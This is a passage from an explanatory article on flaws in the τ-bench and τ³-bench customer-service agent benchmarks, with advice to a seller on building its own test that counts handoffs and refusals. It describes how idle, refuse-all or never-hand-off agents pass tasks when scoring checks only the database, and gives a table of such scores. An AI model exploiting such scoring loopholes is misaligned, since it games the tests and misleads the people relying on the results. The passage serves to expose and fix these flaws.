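The maintainers named the current version τ³-bench in March 2026. It has 375 tasks in four areas, according to Harbor's *tau3-bench* (2026). The project's page, *τ³-bench*, reports more than 75 task fixes, which removed wrong expected actions, clarified ambiguous instructions, corrected impossible constraints and added missing fallback behaviour. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, says many of the fixes came from the community.

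These fixes address a different problem from the one that let the idle agent pass. A task with a wrong answer key needs correcting, but a task in which a customer asks for a forbidden refund is a good test if the scorer also checks what the agent told her. Sierra's short descriptions of the fixes don't mention empty runs, so it's unclear how many τ³-bench tasks an idle agent would pass. The flaw remains in the original version. In the check described in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, an empty run passed five of the 115 retail tasks, or about 4%.

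Rabanser and colleagues left out faulty tasks when they measured confidence, but doing so may not remove the flaw either. The *Benchmark* page of Princeton HAL, a university project that compares agents, describes a cleaned set of 26 airline tasks. The stated reasons for dropping the other tasks all concern errors, so the cleaned set may still include impossible requests that an agent passes by doing nothing.

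### A test that counts handoffs

The seller can write its own test in which handoffs affect the score. Suppose the test has 100 simulated customers, and the agent should solve 60 of their cases, hand 25 to a person and refuse 15. The table shows how four simple agents would score if neither a handoff nor a refusal changed the database.

| Agent | Passes if only the database counts | Passes if the response also counts |
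|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 40 | 0 |
| Hands off every case | 40 | 25 |
| Refuses every request | 40 | 15 |
| Solves the 60, refuses the other 40 | 100 | 75 |

The last agent never hands off a case, yet it gets a perfect score if the score depends only on the database. Zhu and colleagues recommend publishing the scores of trivial agents alongside the real results, which would expose this kind of flaw before anyone relied on the test.

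Even the better score doesn't show which kind of mistake an agent makes. An agent would score 90 whether it kept ten cases it should have handed over or handed over ten it should have kept. At the seller's prices, the missed handoffs would cost up to $600 and the needless ones $60. The seller should therefore report the two kinds of mistake separately, as HiL-Bench does with recall and precision before combining them into Ask-F1.

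The test should run in the same software that will serve customers. The original τ-bench comes with four ways of connecting a model to its tools. One ends the run when the model writes a badly formed tool call, while another tolerates the same mistake, so switching software can change the results even when the agent hasn't changed.

The seller can use the five cases from the mug to the lamp as its first tests. Each test would list the rule that should fire and the lines that the employee's note must contain. The seller can run the tests whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the policy, and add one each time an audit finds a mistake, starting with the case of the customer who received the wrong lamp.
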